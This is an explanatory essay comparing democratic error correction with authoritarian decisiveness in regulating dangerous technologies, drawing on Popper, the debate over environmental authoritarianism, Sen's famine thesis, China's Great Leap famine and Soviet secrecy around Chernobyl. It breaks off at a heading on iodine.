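# Error correction versus decisiveness: how democracies and authoritarian states handle dangerous technologies

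## What do the two claims say?

Governments have to decide how far to allow technologies that can hurt people on a large scale, such as nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals, new drugs and, more recently, artificial intelligence. People who study politics disagree about which kind of government decides more safely. One side favors democracies, because when newspapers can print bad news and voters can dismiss a government, mistakes come to light and people in power have a reason to fix them. The other side thinks authoritarian states have an advantage that matters more. They can restrict a dangerous technology early, and keep restricting it when that starts to cost money, because they don't have to win over voters, courts, legislators and industry. Admirers of China's AI rules make this argument.

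A democracy here is a state whose rulers can lose office in free elections and face criticism from a free press. An authoritarian state is one whose voters cannot remove the rulers and whose rulers limit public criticism. The first side credits democracies with error correction, which means noticing that a policy or technology is doing harm, informing those who can act, and changing course. The second side credits authoritarian states with decisiveness, the ability to adopt a restriction quickly and keep it in effect. A government could have both abilities or neither.

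### From danger to response

Suppose a factory starts using a new solvent that slowly destroys the liver. Five things have to happen for the government to deal with it properly.

1. Noticing. A doctor near the factory sees too many workers with failing livers and suspects the solvent.
2. Reporting. The suspicion reaches a minister who can do something about it, without a manager or a local official burying it on the way.
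3. Motive. The minister has something to lose by doing nothing.
4. Power to act. The minister can order the factory to stop using the solvent, and the factory stops.
5. Reversal. If the solvent later proves harmless and the real culprit was the town's water, the minister can lift the ban and go after the water.

Defenders of democracy claim that democracies are better at noticing and reporting problems, have stronger motives to fix them, and can reverse bad policies more easily. A doctor whose warning a ministry ignores can take it to a free press. Elections make rulers and officials accountable, since they may suffer for failures that become known. A newly elected government can also drop its predecessor's policy without admitting a mistake of its own. The economist Amartya Sen used similar reasoning to explain why democracies avoid famine. On this view, authoritarian rulers are poorly informed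 because subordinates who fear punishment hide bad news and nobody else can report it freely. The usual example is Soviet secrecy after the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl.

The case for authoritarian rule rests mainly on the power to act. Democracies tend to have many veto players, meaning people or bodies whose agreement a government needs before it can change policy. A second chamber, a constitutional court, a coalition partner or a state governor can each delay a ban on the solvent while workers go on breathing it. The four-to-one count of steps doesn't settle which system protects people better, because even a government that knows everything about the solvent protects nobody if it cannot stop the factory.

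### Popper on removing rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the democratic claim its most general form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper*). As he read them, thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked instead who should rule, whether the best, the people or the workers, and he thought this was the wrong place to start.

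Four decades later, in an essay for Der Spiegel, *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), Popper divided all states into those where people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those where they cannot. He argued that it hardly matters who governs as long as the people can remove them peacefully. A government that voters can throw out has "a strong incentive to act in a way that makes people content", but loses that incentive if it feels safe in office. In his view, a party that has lost badly must also learn from its mistakes or disappear.

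The error-correction claim doesn't require wise voters. In an essay for The Economist, *From the archives* (1988), Popper conceded that majorities often misjudge and have even voted for dictatorship. He defended the majority vote only as a "very imperfect procedure" that is the best invented so far.

Popper applied the same thinking to policies. He wanted governments to reform one institution at a time, watch the effects and adjust. He called this method piecemeal social engineering and modelled it on trial and error in science. Authoritarian planners have trouble working this way because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they lose feedback on how their plans are going when they suppress criticism. A safety rule for the solvent suits the piecemeal method because a government can set an exposure limit, count the people who get sick, and then tighten or loosen the limit.

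Popper had tyrants and grand social blueprints in mind, though, and his theory fits some technologies less well. He wrote in 1988 that voters are qualified to judge a government because they have lived under it and felt the results. That is a fair description of harm they have already suffered, but they have little to go on when a disease takes thirty years to appear or an accident has not happened yet. One vote every few years also has to cover taxes, schools and wars along with any dangerous technology. And permanent officials make many of the decisions about reactors and drugs, though Popper himself thought it difficult, if not impossible, to hold such officials accountable.

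Popper also objected that when several parties govern in coalition, voters cannot tell whom to blame, and each party can lose a few per cent of its vote without anyone seeing the result as a verdict. He therefore preferred two large parties and clear majorities, as in Britain and the United States. The United States is an awkward example because, as the Internet Encyclopedia article points out, one party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress. A government with few veto players can act quickly and has nobody else to blame, so up to a point the arrangement Popper preferred serves both decisiveness and error correction, which are usually treated as opposed.

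### The authoritarian claim, from the environmental debate

Some of the bluntest advocates of the opposite claim were people worried about climate change. By the mid-2000s the evidence of human influence on the climate had grown stronger while emissions kept rising, and some scientists lost patience with elected governments. *Exceptional Circumstances*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the American climate researcher James Hansen as saying in 2007 that "the democratic process does not work". The British scientist James Lovelock compared climate change to war and thought that democracy might have to be suspended until the crisis was over.

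David Shearman, an emeritus professor of medicine in Adelaide, and Joseph Wayne Smith, a philosopher by training, expressed this impatience in a book, *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007). Shearman's article *Democracy and climate change*, from the same year, argues that evolution has left people poor at caring about distant threats, and that politicians who need votes cannot ask for sacrifices in growth or living standards. It adds that industry buys influence by lobbying, funding think-tanks and swapping staff with the civil service. Shearman proposed an "authoritarianism of experts" and suggested that non-Western states, including China, might get results while the West went on debating.

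Shearman's main example was Australia under John Howard, prime minister since 1996. He describes a government that shut out climate scientists, ended research, gave fossil-fuel lobbyists ready access and relied on economic modelling from a state bureau that took money from polluting industries. These charges are serious, but they do not show that the government lacked the power to act. Howard's ministers could have restricted emissions but did not want to, and bad news had trouble reaching them because they preferred not to hear it. In terms of the solvent example, the failures were in reporting and motive, where democracies are supposed to be strong. This weakens the democratic claim but does little to support the authoritarian one, because a dictator with the same friends in the coal industry would have behaved the same way and could have stayed in power. Shearman concedes that public opinion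 had forced Howard into some action by 2007, and in November of that year voters removed his government.

The book's position is also less definite than its title suggests. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *My 2007 ‘Climate Book of the Year’* (2026), found that Shearman and Smith waver between rule by "philosopher kings" and a "reformed democracy" with better-educated leaders. Hulme does not think the book is especially well argued, but chose it for its timing. He counted 529 academic citations of it in 18 years.

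The political scientist Mark Beeson made a more careful version of the claim in "The coming of environmental authoritarianism", a 2010 article in Environmental Politics. He expected population growth, development and environmental damage to overwhelm weak states in East Asia, especially Southeast Asia, and make authoritarian rule more common. China's economic success would add to the attraction. He called it a "dispiriting" possibility that such regimes might cope better than some of the region's democracies. Unlike Shearman, Beeson was making a tentative forecast, not recommending a form of government.

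Beeson's later article, *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative* (2017), shows how much the claim of authoritarian decisiveness assumes. It takes up Bruce Gilley's definition of authoritarian environmentalism, which concentrates authority in "a few executive agencies manned by capable and uncorrupt elites". This definition assumes much of what the argument needs to prove, since capable and honest officials would improve almost any government. Beeson asks whether China has such officials, and describes rival agencies, patronage networks, an environment ministry much weaker than the economic planners, and provinces that have never reliably carried out orders from Beijing. Decisiveness requires both formal central power and restrictions that are enforced in practice.

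More recent writers make the claim conditionally. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that a government must first of all keep its people safe, and that when democratic procedures prevent this in an emergency, legitimacy may require suspending them. He offers the argument as a warning to act on climate before such an emergency arises, and says that whether authoritarian rule performs better is an empirical question. But he also gives examples of democracy obstructing climate policy, such as voters in Washington State rejecting a carbon tax and protesters in France fighting a rise in fuel taxes.

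Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, grant that democracies have a "preponderance of veto players" and that polluting industries often find allies in both management and labour unions. But they argue that ordering a policy does not ensure that it works. Rulers who silence critics cut themselves off from the people who could tell them that a policy is failing. They also argue that no one can guarantee that the dictator who takes power will be the one the environmentalists wanted, or that this dictator will stay in power.

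They add that constitutional democracies already have a way of acting fast. Under emergency powers, a government acts first, and legislators, judges and voters review the action afterwards. Even outside a declared emergency, an elected executive can move abruptly. In 2026 the White House invoked export controls against the AI company Anthropic, which then took its Claude Fable model offline for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank in Washington, criticised the episode as arbitrary. Democracies can therefore act quickly too, though critics of the White House's action would say it also shows why speed alone is a poor goal.

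### False approvals and false bans

A government can make two kinds of error about a technology. It can allow a dangerous one, which is a false approval, or stop a safe one, which is a false ban. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls medicines through what *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The FDA would make a false approval if it allowed a drug that causes liver failure, and a false ban if it blocked a drug that would have saved people.

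A little arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous one goes on sale, and B the benefit that people lose if a safe one does not. Banning is the better bet when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, that is, when p > B / (B + H).

With H at 90 and B at 10, a ban makes sense once the chance of danger passes 10 per cent. Suppose instead that the country is good at error correction. Doctors report the first injuries, and the regulator listens and withdraws the product before it has done more than 10 units of harm. The threshold then rises to 50 per cent. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pull a drug from the market after approving it, which makes the approval reversible in practice. A government with that ability can let more products through. A government that will not hear about the injuries, or cannot withdraw the product,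 has to get more right at the start, so early restriction is worth more to it. The calculation changes again if the worst harm arrives before anyone can withdraw the product.

False approvals are also easier to notice than false bans. When an approved drug harms patients, their relatives, lawyers and sometimes reporters can draw attention to it. People who stay ill because a drug was wrongly banned seldom know that the ban harmed them, since they never heard of the drug. A free press is therefore likely to be better at exposing false approvals than false bans, though companies that want to sell a banned product will complain loudly. The opinion article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a similar complaint about AI, warning that delaying a model could hold back drug discovery, medical diagnosis and growth across the whole economy. Those losses are real if the model is safe,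 but the regulator was still trying to find out whether it was. In the case of Claude Fable, the Cato Institute complained that no one knew what had made the model too dangerous to release.

### Degrees of democracy

"Democracy" and "authoritarian state" are two ends of a scale, and many countries fall between them. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare break democracy into parts: ways of choosing and removing rulers, rights such as free political expression, and the division of authority among branches and levels of government. A country can have one part without the others. A president might win honest elections while friends of the government own the television stations. That president would still have a motive to correct errors, but the errors would be harder to notice and report. A one-party state might jail its opponents and still let journalists write about polluted rivers.

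The number of veto players varies separately from whether a state is democratic or authoritarian. A prime minister with a solid majority and a weak second chamber may pass a ban faster than an authoritarian leader whose ministries are fighting each other.

A state's ability to handle a dangerous technology also depends on things that have little to do with elections. To find out what the solvent does, it needs laboratories and doctors, and to stop its use it needs inspectors who turn up and refuse bribes. Rich countries can pay for these more easily than poor ones, whoever governs them. Lazar and Wallace, who firmly favour democracy, cite research in which the democracies that do most about climate change are those with little corruption. Stability matters too. In a 2009 working paper, *Is Democratisation Bad for Global Warming?*, Burnell suggested that among developing countries a stable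 authoritarian government might be better placed to deal with climate change than a country in political transition. A country moving towards democracy may have lost the old regime's control over its officials before it has a working system for replacing bad ones.

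## Why did Amartya Sen think democracies prevent famines, and was he right?

The best-known evidence that democracies correct their mistakes comes from famines. Amartya Sen, who won the Nobel Prize for economics in 1998, saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child. It killed two to three million people, four years before India became independent. India has had severe droughts and floods since independence but, by Sen's account, no substantial famine. Sen (1999) wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" with a relatively free press. Rich countries seldom have famines under any government, so the claim matters most for poor democracies such as India and Botswana.

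### How elections and newspapers work against famine

Sen argued that people can starve even when there is food to buy, because they have lost the income to pay for it. A drought, for example, ruins the harvest but also puts farm labourers out of work. Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, but prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could afford. A government can therefore prevent most of the deaths by restoring incomes, for instance by paying people to build roads. This is fairly cheap. Daniel Davies (2005), in the blog post *Sen on famines and democracy*, estimated that the poorest tenth of a population may consume only 3 per cent of national output, and that about 1.5 per cent of output would restore their usual consumption.

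Getting a government to make the effort is harder. Sen (1996), in *Freedom Favors Development*, points out that famines kill millions but never kings, ministers or generals. Rulers who face no elections and no public criticism lose nothing when the poor starve. Elections "spread the penalty of famine to the ruling groups".

A famine rarely affects more than 5 to 10 per cent of a population, so the victims alone would seldom decide an election. In *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines*, the political theorist Lawrence Hamilton explains Sen's view that famines bring down governments because they outrage many people who are in no danger of starving. Those people have to hear about the famine first, so whether voters punish the government depends on the press.

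A free press also supplies information that officials might prefer to hide, such as early reports of failed crops and lost jobs. Sen calls newspapers and an active opposition the best "early warning system" a threatened country can have. The same report can reach both a minister who wants to help but doesn't know where help is needed and voters who will punish a minister who knew and did nothing. The Chinese case shows that it makes a difference whether informing the minister or informing the voters matters more.

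India's famine relief system is older than its democracy. Drèze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, trace it to the Famine Commission of 1880, which recommended public work at a subsistence wage for those who could work and free relief for those who could not. Regional Famine Codes set out how officials should recognise a famine and respond to it, but did not oblige anyone to declare one. In 1943 the governor of Bengal explained to the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because he would then have had to provide the relief. After independence, opposition politicians, reporters and rural voters made such evasion much riskier. Drèze and Sen call this political pressure the trigger for the relief system.

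The system faced a severe test in Maharashtra, a western state of some 50 million people, where the rains failed three years running in the early 1970s. Cereal production in 1972–73 fell to 51 kilograms a head, less than a third of what the average Indian normally ate. At the worst point the state employed nearly five million labourers on public works, mostly for cash. Traders brought in grain for them to buy, despite rules against moving it between states. Drèze and Sen found very little evidence of starvation deaths or a higher death rate. People ate less, but landowners cut back about as much as labourers did.

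Sen's short statements make democracy's effect look more abrupt than his longer work does. In 1999 he wrote that Indian famines "disappeared suddenly" once the country had multiparty democracy and a free press. But in his book with Drèze, famines had already started to become less frequent in the first half of the century, under British rule and while food production per head was falling. The relief codes were probably part of the reason. Democracy then made it hard for officials to ignore the codes as they had in 1943.

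A comparison of Indian states gives more direct evidence of the press's effect. If Sen is right, states with more newspaper readers should do more for people when crops fail. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested this by following sixteen states over time. They measured need by food grain production and flood damage to crops, and the response by the amount of food the state distributed and its spending on disaster relief. State governments responded more strongly to the same loss where newspaper circulation was higher and where politicians were more accountable to voters.

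All sixteen states belong to one democracy, so the result cannot come from a general difference between democratic and authoritarian countries. Newspaper circulation may partly reflect something else, such as literacy, since people who can read are also better at making demands on officials. Relief spending is also only an indirect measure of how many people survived. The study still supports the part of Sen's argument that national comparisons leave most uncertain, which is that newspapers and electoral pressure change what a government does after a bad harvest.

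### China's famine of 1958–61

Sen mainly contrasts India with China. In the late 1950s Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farming. The famine that followed was the largest on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million excess deaths. China was in many ways ahead of India economically, but it had no opposition party or independent newspaper to attack the policy, and the government kept to it for three years.

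The Chinese state took more grain from the villages as harvests shrank. By Drèze and Sen's figures, grain output per head was 17 per cent below its 1956–57 average in 1959 and 30 per cent below it in 1960. The state took 15 to 17 per cent of the harvest in 1956 and 1957, and 28 per cent in 1959. Net exports of cereals more than doubled between 1957 and 1959, to 4.2 million tons.

False reports explain much of this, and they are an extreme case of the information problem that authoritarian rulers face. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that local officials competed to exaggerate their yields to satisfy Mao's hopes for the Great Leap. An official who reported twice the real harvest could expect Beijing to claim its share of the inflated figure, and villagers had to make up the difference from their own food. At one point national leaders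 believed they had 100 million tons more grain than they did. According to the paper, the central government failed to recognise how widespread the famine was and organised no systematic relief until two years after it began.

Meng and colleagues found that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside as a whole still had about 2,330 calories per person per day, almost three times what they estimate people needed to stay alive. So some rural areas must have had far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates during the famine were higher in the provinces that produced more food per head, a pattern that did not appear in other years and that exaggeration alone does not explain.

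Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government set its grain quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from more fertile regions. They did not lower the quota if the harvest failed. In a simplified example from the paper, two regions each need 100 tons of food to live on, and both lose a fifth of their harvest in a bad year.

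| Tons of grain | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

People in the fertile region go hungry even though they grew more food and the two regions together still have 201 tons when they need 200. Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this inflexible system caused 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. They think exaggerated harvest reports also contributed by making the quotas even less realistic.

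The quotas were inflexible partly because Beijing could not get reliable information. Local leaders had often underreported their harvests to keep more grain for their villages, and a quota that ignored their reports gave them less reason to lie. Checking a harvest could take more than a year, and a political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who would have done it. An elected government would also have been slow to learn what each county had harvested, because China was huge and poor, with war-damaged transport and few rural telephones. But it would have been much less likely to remain ignorant, or pretend to be, after millions had died.

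Historians who have worked in Chinese archives doubt that the leaders' ignorance was the main problem. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Frank Dikötter writes that Mao received many reports of conditions in the countryside and still demanded more grain. At a secret meeting in March 1959, he ordered the party to take up to a third of the grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was soon evident and that leaders deliberately ignored it. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, before the deadliest months, but the leadership did not reduce the grain quotas.

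The two accounts can both be partly true, since Mao could have known that people were starving without knowing how little grain there was. But they imply different remedies. If Beijing was mainly misinformed, an honest statistical office might have saved millions without any elections. If Mao knew and did not care enough, better statistics would have done little, and starving people, or others acting for them, would have needed some way to threaten his position. Mao himself preferred the first explanation. In 1962 he told 7,000 officials that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below". Sen notes that Mao wanted democracy only for the information it provides, and left out its effect on a ruler's incentives.

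### Famines in democracies

Sen's rule allows no exceptions, so critics have looked for counterexamples. The most serious Indian candidate is the 1966–67 drought in Bihar, a poor northern state. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) argues in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* that it was a famine by Sen's own standards. One survey found that average food intake in several areas fell from 2,200 calories a day to about 1,200. In the worst-hit areas, labourers got 1,210 calories a day, while farmers with land got 1,840. The state's death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per thousand, against a normal rate of about 10, and the government declared a famine that April.

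Drèze and Sen call Bihar a "near-famine" and concede that the authorities handled it less well than the later drought in Maharashtra, with landless labourers bearing most of the hardship. Bihar had roughly 50 million people, so an extra 3.9 deaths per thousand would come to about 200,000 deaths, or 0.4 per cent of the population. China had about 650 million people and lost between 2.5 and 7 per cent of them, though over three years. Indian death registration was patchy, and the Bihar figure could be much too high or much too low, but it is hard to see why 200,000 deaths should count as only a near-famine.

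Bihar is also a problem for Sen's argument because its free press did not correct an obvious mistake. India restricted trade in grain between its states, and by August 1967 rice cost more than three times as much in Bihar as in prosperous Punjab. Traders would have moved grain towards the hungry if the government had let them. According to research cited by Myhrvold-Hanssen, Bihar's newspapers turned the crisis into a political drama and accepted the official explanation that drought was to blame.

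Hunger later struck two African countries with elected governments, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Malawi's government had sold its grain reserve shortly before the crisis, and estimates of the deaths range from a few hundred into the thousands. Niger's president publicly denied that there was a famine. Both governments made the kind of error that elections and newspapers are supposed to discourage.

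A defender of Sen can reply that these were not famines, or that these were not functioning democracies. Davies shows how flexible both replies are. He calls Malawi only "borderline democratic" and counts its food crisis of 2002–03 as a famine averted, although people had already died of hunger there early in 2002. He takes Sen to mean by famine mass death from starvation itself, which excludes people who are weakened by malnutrition and then die of disease. Sen also listed Zimbabwe among his poor democracies in 1999, when Robert Mugabe had been in power for almost two decades. It seems unfair to disqualify Malawi because of its famine if Mugabe's Zimbabwe counts as a democracy for avoiding one. Davies suspects that the rule is worded to rule out counterexamples.

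Zimbabwe also appears in one of Sen's better comparisons. Between 1979–81 and 1983–84, food production fell by 38 per cent in Zimbabwe and 17 per cent in Botswana, and neither had a famine. It fell by only 11 or 12 per cent in Sudan and Ethiopia, yet both had terrible famines, so weather cannot be the whole explanation. Sen credits opposition and a relatively uncensored press with preventing famine in Zimbabwe and Botswana. But Ethiopia and Sudan were also fighting civil wars in those years, and war interrupts farming and relief under any kind of government.

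Sudan had another famine in 1986–89, when it did have competitive elections and a free press. Myhrvold-Hanssen explains that the victims lived in the south, which had too few seats in the national assembly and received little attention from the newspapers. Sen's theory accounts for this quite well, because the voters who could have punished the government were not outraged. He had warned in 1996 that democracy protects a minority badly when the majority feels no sympathy for it.

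There are also exceptions among undemocratic states. Nigeria was under military rule during a drought in 1973–74, but its relatively free newspapers helped get relief to the north. Davies says Kenya has a very good record of preventing famine, although it was undemocratic for much of its history. He proposes instead that a government has no excuse for a famine if it cares about its people and controls its territory. He thinks democracies are more likely to care, but that some dictatorships do too.

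The strong version of Sen's claim, that democracies never have famines, is therefore either false or true only by definition. A weaker version is much more defensible. A government that faces elections and a free press is much less likely to let a famine run for years, and no democracy has had a famine close in scale to that of the Great Leap Forward. This is an important benefit, but it doesn't guarantee protection for a group the majority doesn't care about.

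### The hunger that voters tolerate

Sen himself made the comparison most damaging to India. In the mid-1980s India's death rate was 12 per thousand and China's was 7. Drèze and Sen calculated that, in a population of 781 million, this difference meant 3.9 million additional deaths a year in India from undernourishment, disease and lack of medical care. At that rate India lost more people about every eight years than China had lost in its whole famine, even by an estimate of 29.5 million famine deaths.

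The calculation is crude because it ignores age differences between the two populations, and Drèze and Sen had doubts about China's official death figures. But only a very large error would make the problem disappear. China had sent medical workers into its villages and distributed food through public channels, and most of India had nothing comparable. China's life expectancy rose from the low forties to the high sixties while incomes were still low.

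Drèze and Sen blame the way news and politics work. Starvation makes headlines and brings down ministers, but the death of a child who is always a little underfed, from diarrhoea in an ordinary year, does neither. Such deaths appear mainly in statistics, and opposition parties struggle to blame them on any particular decision. The pressures that protect Indians from famine therefore do little to prevent chronic undernourishment, which kills more of them.

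This does not mean that China's form of government was better at public health. Its rulers could expand rural medicine without public consent, but they could also let it decay. In 1977, 90 per cent of rural production brigades had cooperative medical insurance. By 1985, after the economic reforms of 1979, only about 34 per cent did. Drèze and Sen think authoritarian politics made such an abrupt cut possible. Within India, the state of Kerala had a life expectancy of 66 years in the late 1970s, compared with 52 for the country as a whole. Kerala was poor, but its people were unusually well educated and demanded medical care. Democracy allowed Kerala to achieve this but did not produce the same result in the rest of India.

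### From famines to dangerous technologies

Sen believed that democracy helps prevent economic and social disasters in general, but he called famine "the easiest case to analyze". It is also an unusually easy case for democracy to handle, because reporters can photograph hungry people and readers need no training to understand what is wrong. Reporters have much less to show when a solvent slowly destroys factory workers' livers.

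Famines also develop at a speed that suits error correction. A failed harvest gives some months' warning, so news of it can still reach the government in time to save most of the people at risk, and any deaths come soon enough for voters to blame the government in office. By contrast, a minister who approves a harmful solvent has probably retired by the time workers fall ill. A minister who bans it in time may get little credit, since voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster.

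Voters must also be able to connect the harm to a decision before they can punish anyone for it. In a famine the decision is usually plain, because the government either sent relief or didn't. Liver disease may come from the solvent, the town's water or alcohol, and the factory's owners have an interest in keeping the cause in dispute. Even in Bihar, where the harm was obvious, the government could blame the weather for high prices that its own trade rules had helped to cause.

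Finally, a government that decides to stop a famine knows how to do it and can afford it. Wages and grain will keep most people alive, even if the relief starts late. A technological accident may have no such remedy. When a reactor explodes, the harm is quick and results from someone's decisions, but the government cannot undo the release of radioactive material. If the accident is reported honestly, people can still get away from the radiation.

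## What did Soviet secrecy do at Chernobyl?

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted nothing in public for almost three days. For a decade before the explosion, secrecy had kept the people who ran the reactor from knowing how dangerous it was. After the explosion, secrecy kept millions of others from protecting themselves.

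### The flaw in the control rods

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. Neutrons split uranium atoms in the fuel, which releases heat and more neutrons, and graphite around the fuel helps keep this chain reaction going. Water carries the heat away but also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so if too much water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil still more.

Operators controlled the reaction with rods of neutron-absorbing material, which they lowered into the core from above. Most of these rods had a length of graphite hanging below them, which kept water out of the space left by a raised rod. When an operator pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out first. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction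 at the bottom of the core could grow stronger for some seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

The flaw mattered little as long as enough control rods were already partly inserted, and plant rules required the equivalent of at least 15. A Soviet commission reinvestigated the accident in 1990 and 1991 and reported that, with the equivalent of only seven rods inserted, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, reprinted the commission's findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

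On the night of the explosion, the operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and they withdrew almost all the control rods to raise it again. No one knows for certain what set off the final surge. The IAEA's experts thought the shutdown itself probably contributed decisively, because it lowered nearly all the rods at once.

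### What Leningrad and Ignalina had already shown

Something similar had happened at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, on 30 November 1975. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the night mainly from workers' memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine and the reactor shut down. To restart it quickly, the shift broke the rules and withdrew nearly all the control rods. Power built up in one small part of the core, a fuel channel burst, and the plant released radioactive material over the surrounding area without warning anybody.

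The official explanation for the Leningrad accident of 30 November 1975 was a manufacturing defect in the channel. But the experts who studied the accident must have suspected the design, since the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific adviser, called in 1976 for an additional, faster shutdown system. Chernobyl did not get one until after 1986. The government had approved the design of two more RBMKs for Chernobyl, including the one that exploded, the day after the Leningrad accident.

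Chernobyl's operators never learned what had gone wrong at Leningrad, largely because the two plants belonged to different ministries. Leningrad came under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons under a deliberately dull name. Chernobyl came under the Ministry of Power, whose staff could neither join the inquiry nor read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, happened to be at Leningrad that week. He went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log, because the director had forbidden his staff to share such information with the other ministry.

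Some of the lessons did get through, but in a nearly useless form. According to Yusov and colleagues, the inquiry led to more control rods, better automatic controls and the 15-rod minimum. Chernobyl's operators knew the minimum but thought it was there to help spread power evenly through a very large core. Nobody had explained that it also determined whether the reactor would shut down safely. The way the reserve was measured didn't make it seem urgent either. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

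Secrecy explains the second warning less well. In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the rods could briefly raise the power. Engineers at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, found the same thing that winter. This time the chief designer wrote to the other RBMK plants and promised to change the rods and limit how many operators could withdraw completely, but neither change happened. The 1992 IAEA report concludes that people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that the problem was apparently forgotten.

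A free press might not have caught this, because few reporters would have understood a letter about graphite displacers, but a strong independent regulator should have. Until 1984, however, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the weapons ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The committee approved a safety report for Chernobyl's new units that listed no violations of the safety rules, although the later commission found many.

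The operators might have behaved differently if they had known that the emergency button could speed up the reaction. They had strong reasons to keep going, since Soviet plants rewarded output and punished stoppages, and they were willing to change the test as they went along. But knowing about the button would have given them a much better reason to respect the 15-rod rule, which they thought was about distributing power.

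Some bad news reached Soviet leaders despite the secrecy. In February 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent the party's Central Committee a report on faulty construction at Chernobyl, which appears in UMD Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986). People living near the plant could not read about these defects.

### The first week

The order of events matters here, because the usual story runs together ignorance and lying.

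- **26 April, about 1.24 a.m.** The reactor explodes. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, tells Moscow that the fire is out and the reactor undamaged. The first official report to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, adds that there is no need to evacuate anyone.
- **26 April, daytime.** Moscow sends a commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister. In Pripyat, the plant workers' town of nearly 50,000 people, residents spend a hot Saturday outside. Macleod (2016), in *Chernobyl*, describes them fishing and sunbathing while children cycle to a bridge to watch the fire engines.
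- **27 April, 2 p.m.** Buses begin to evacuate Pripyat, and by evening the town is almost empty.
- **28 April.** Swedish scientists detect fallout and work out that it comes from a Soviet reactor. That evening Soviet television broadcasts a statement a few sentences long.
- **29 April.** Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, tells the Politburo that the situation is "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed".
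- **1 May.** Kiev, about 100 kilometres to the south, holds its May Day parade as usual, a day after the wind has turned towards the city.

Much of this comes from the Soviet papers collected in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). They do not show whether Bryukhanov was lying or could not believe what had happened. Either way, Moscow spent the first hours acting on a false report. Vladimir Gubarev, science editor of the party newspaper Pravda, wrote in a secret letter to the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat had been evident within an hour, but that there was no evacuation plan and local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

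The evacuation took a day and a half to begin, partly because of confusion and partly because the Soviet system left local officials afraid to make the decision. But officials could have told people to stay indoors and shut their windows without knowing the reactor's condition, so their silence about the radiation was concealment from the start.

The Soviet government's silence is much harder to excuse from 27 April. It had just evacuated a town, so it knew the accident was serious, yet it announced nothing until the Swedes had found the fallout. The CIA first heard of the accident on 28 April, from Sweden, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). The Kiev parade took place two days after Dolgikh's report. A few hours outdoors probably did the marchers little harm, but the parade gave everyone who saw it the impression that there was nothing to fear.

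Sweden's experience shows that openness doesn't remove confusion, though people there at least knew there was something to ask about. The Swedish radiation protection institute published what it knew and still found that the public was often dissatisfied, because its advice changed as new measurements came in and gave figures in confusing units.

The concealment continued after the announcement. On 8 May the Soviet health ministry secretly raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and later a member of the Soviet parliament, believes this explains why hospitals soon discharged many of the 10,000 people they had admitted. It may explain some of the discharges, but doctors would also have admitted many people for observation who turned out not to be ill. Governments also often allow higher doses in an emergency.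 It is harder to defend the authorities' order in August to spread radioactive meat as widely as possible around the country and mix it into sausages and tinned food, one part to ten of clean meat.

### Iodine in the milk

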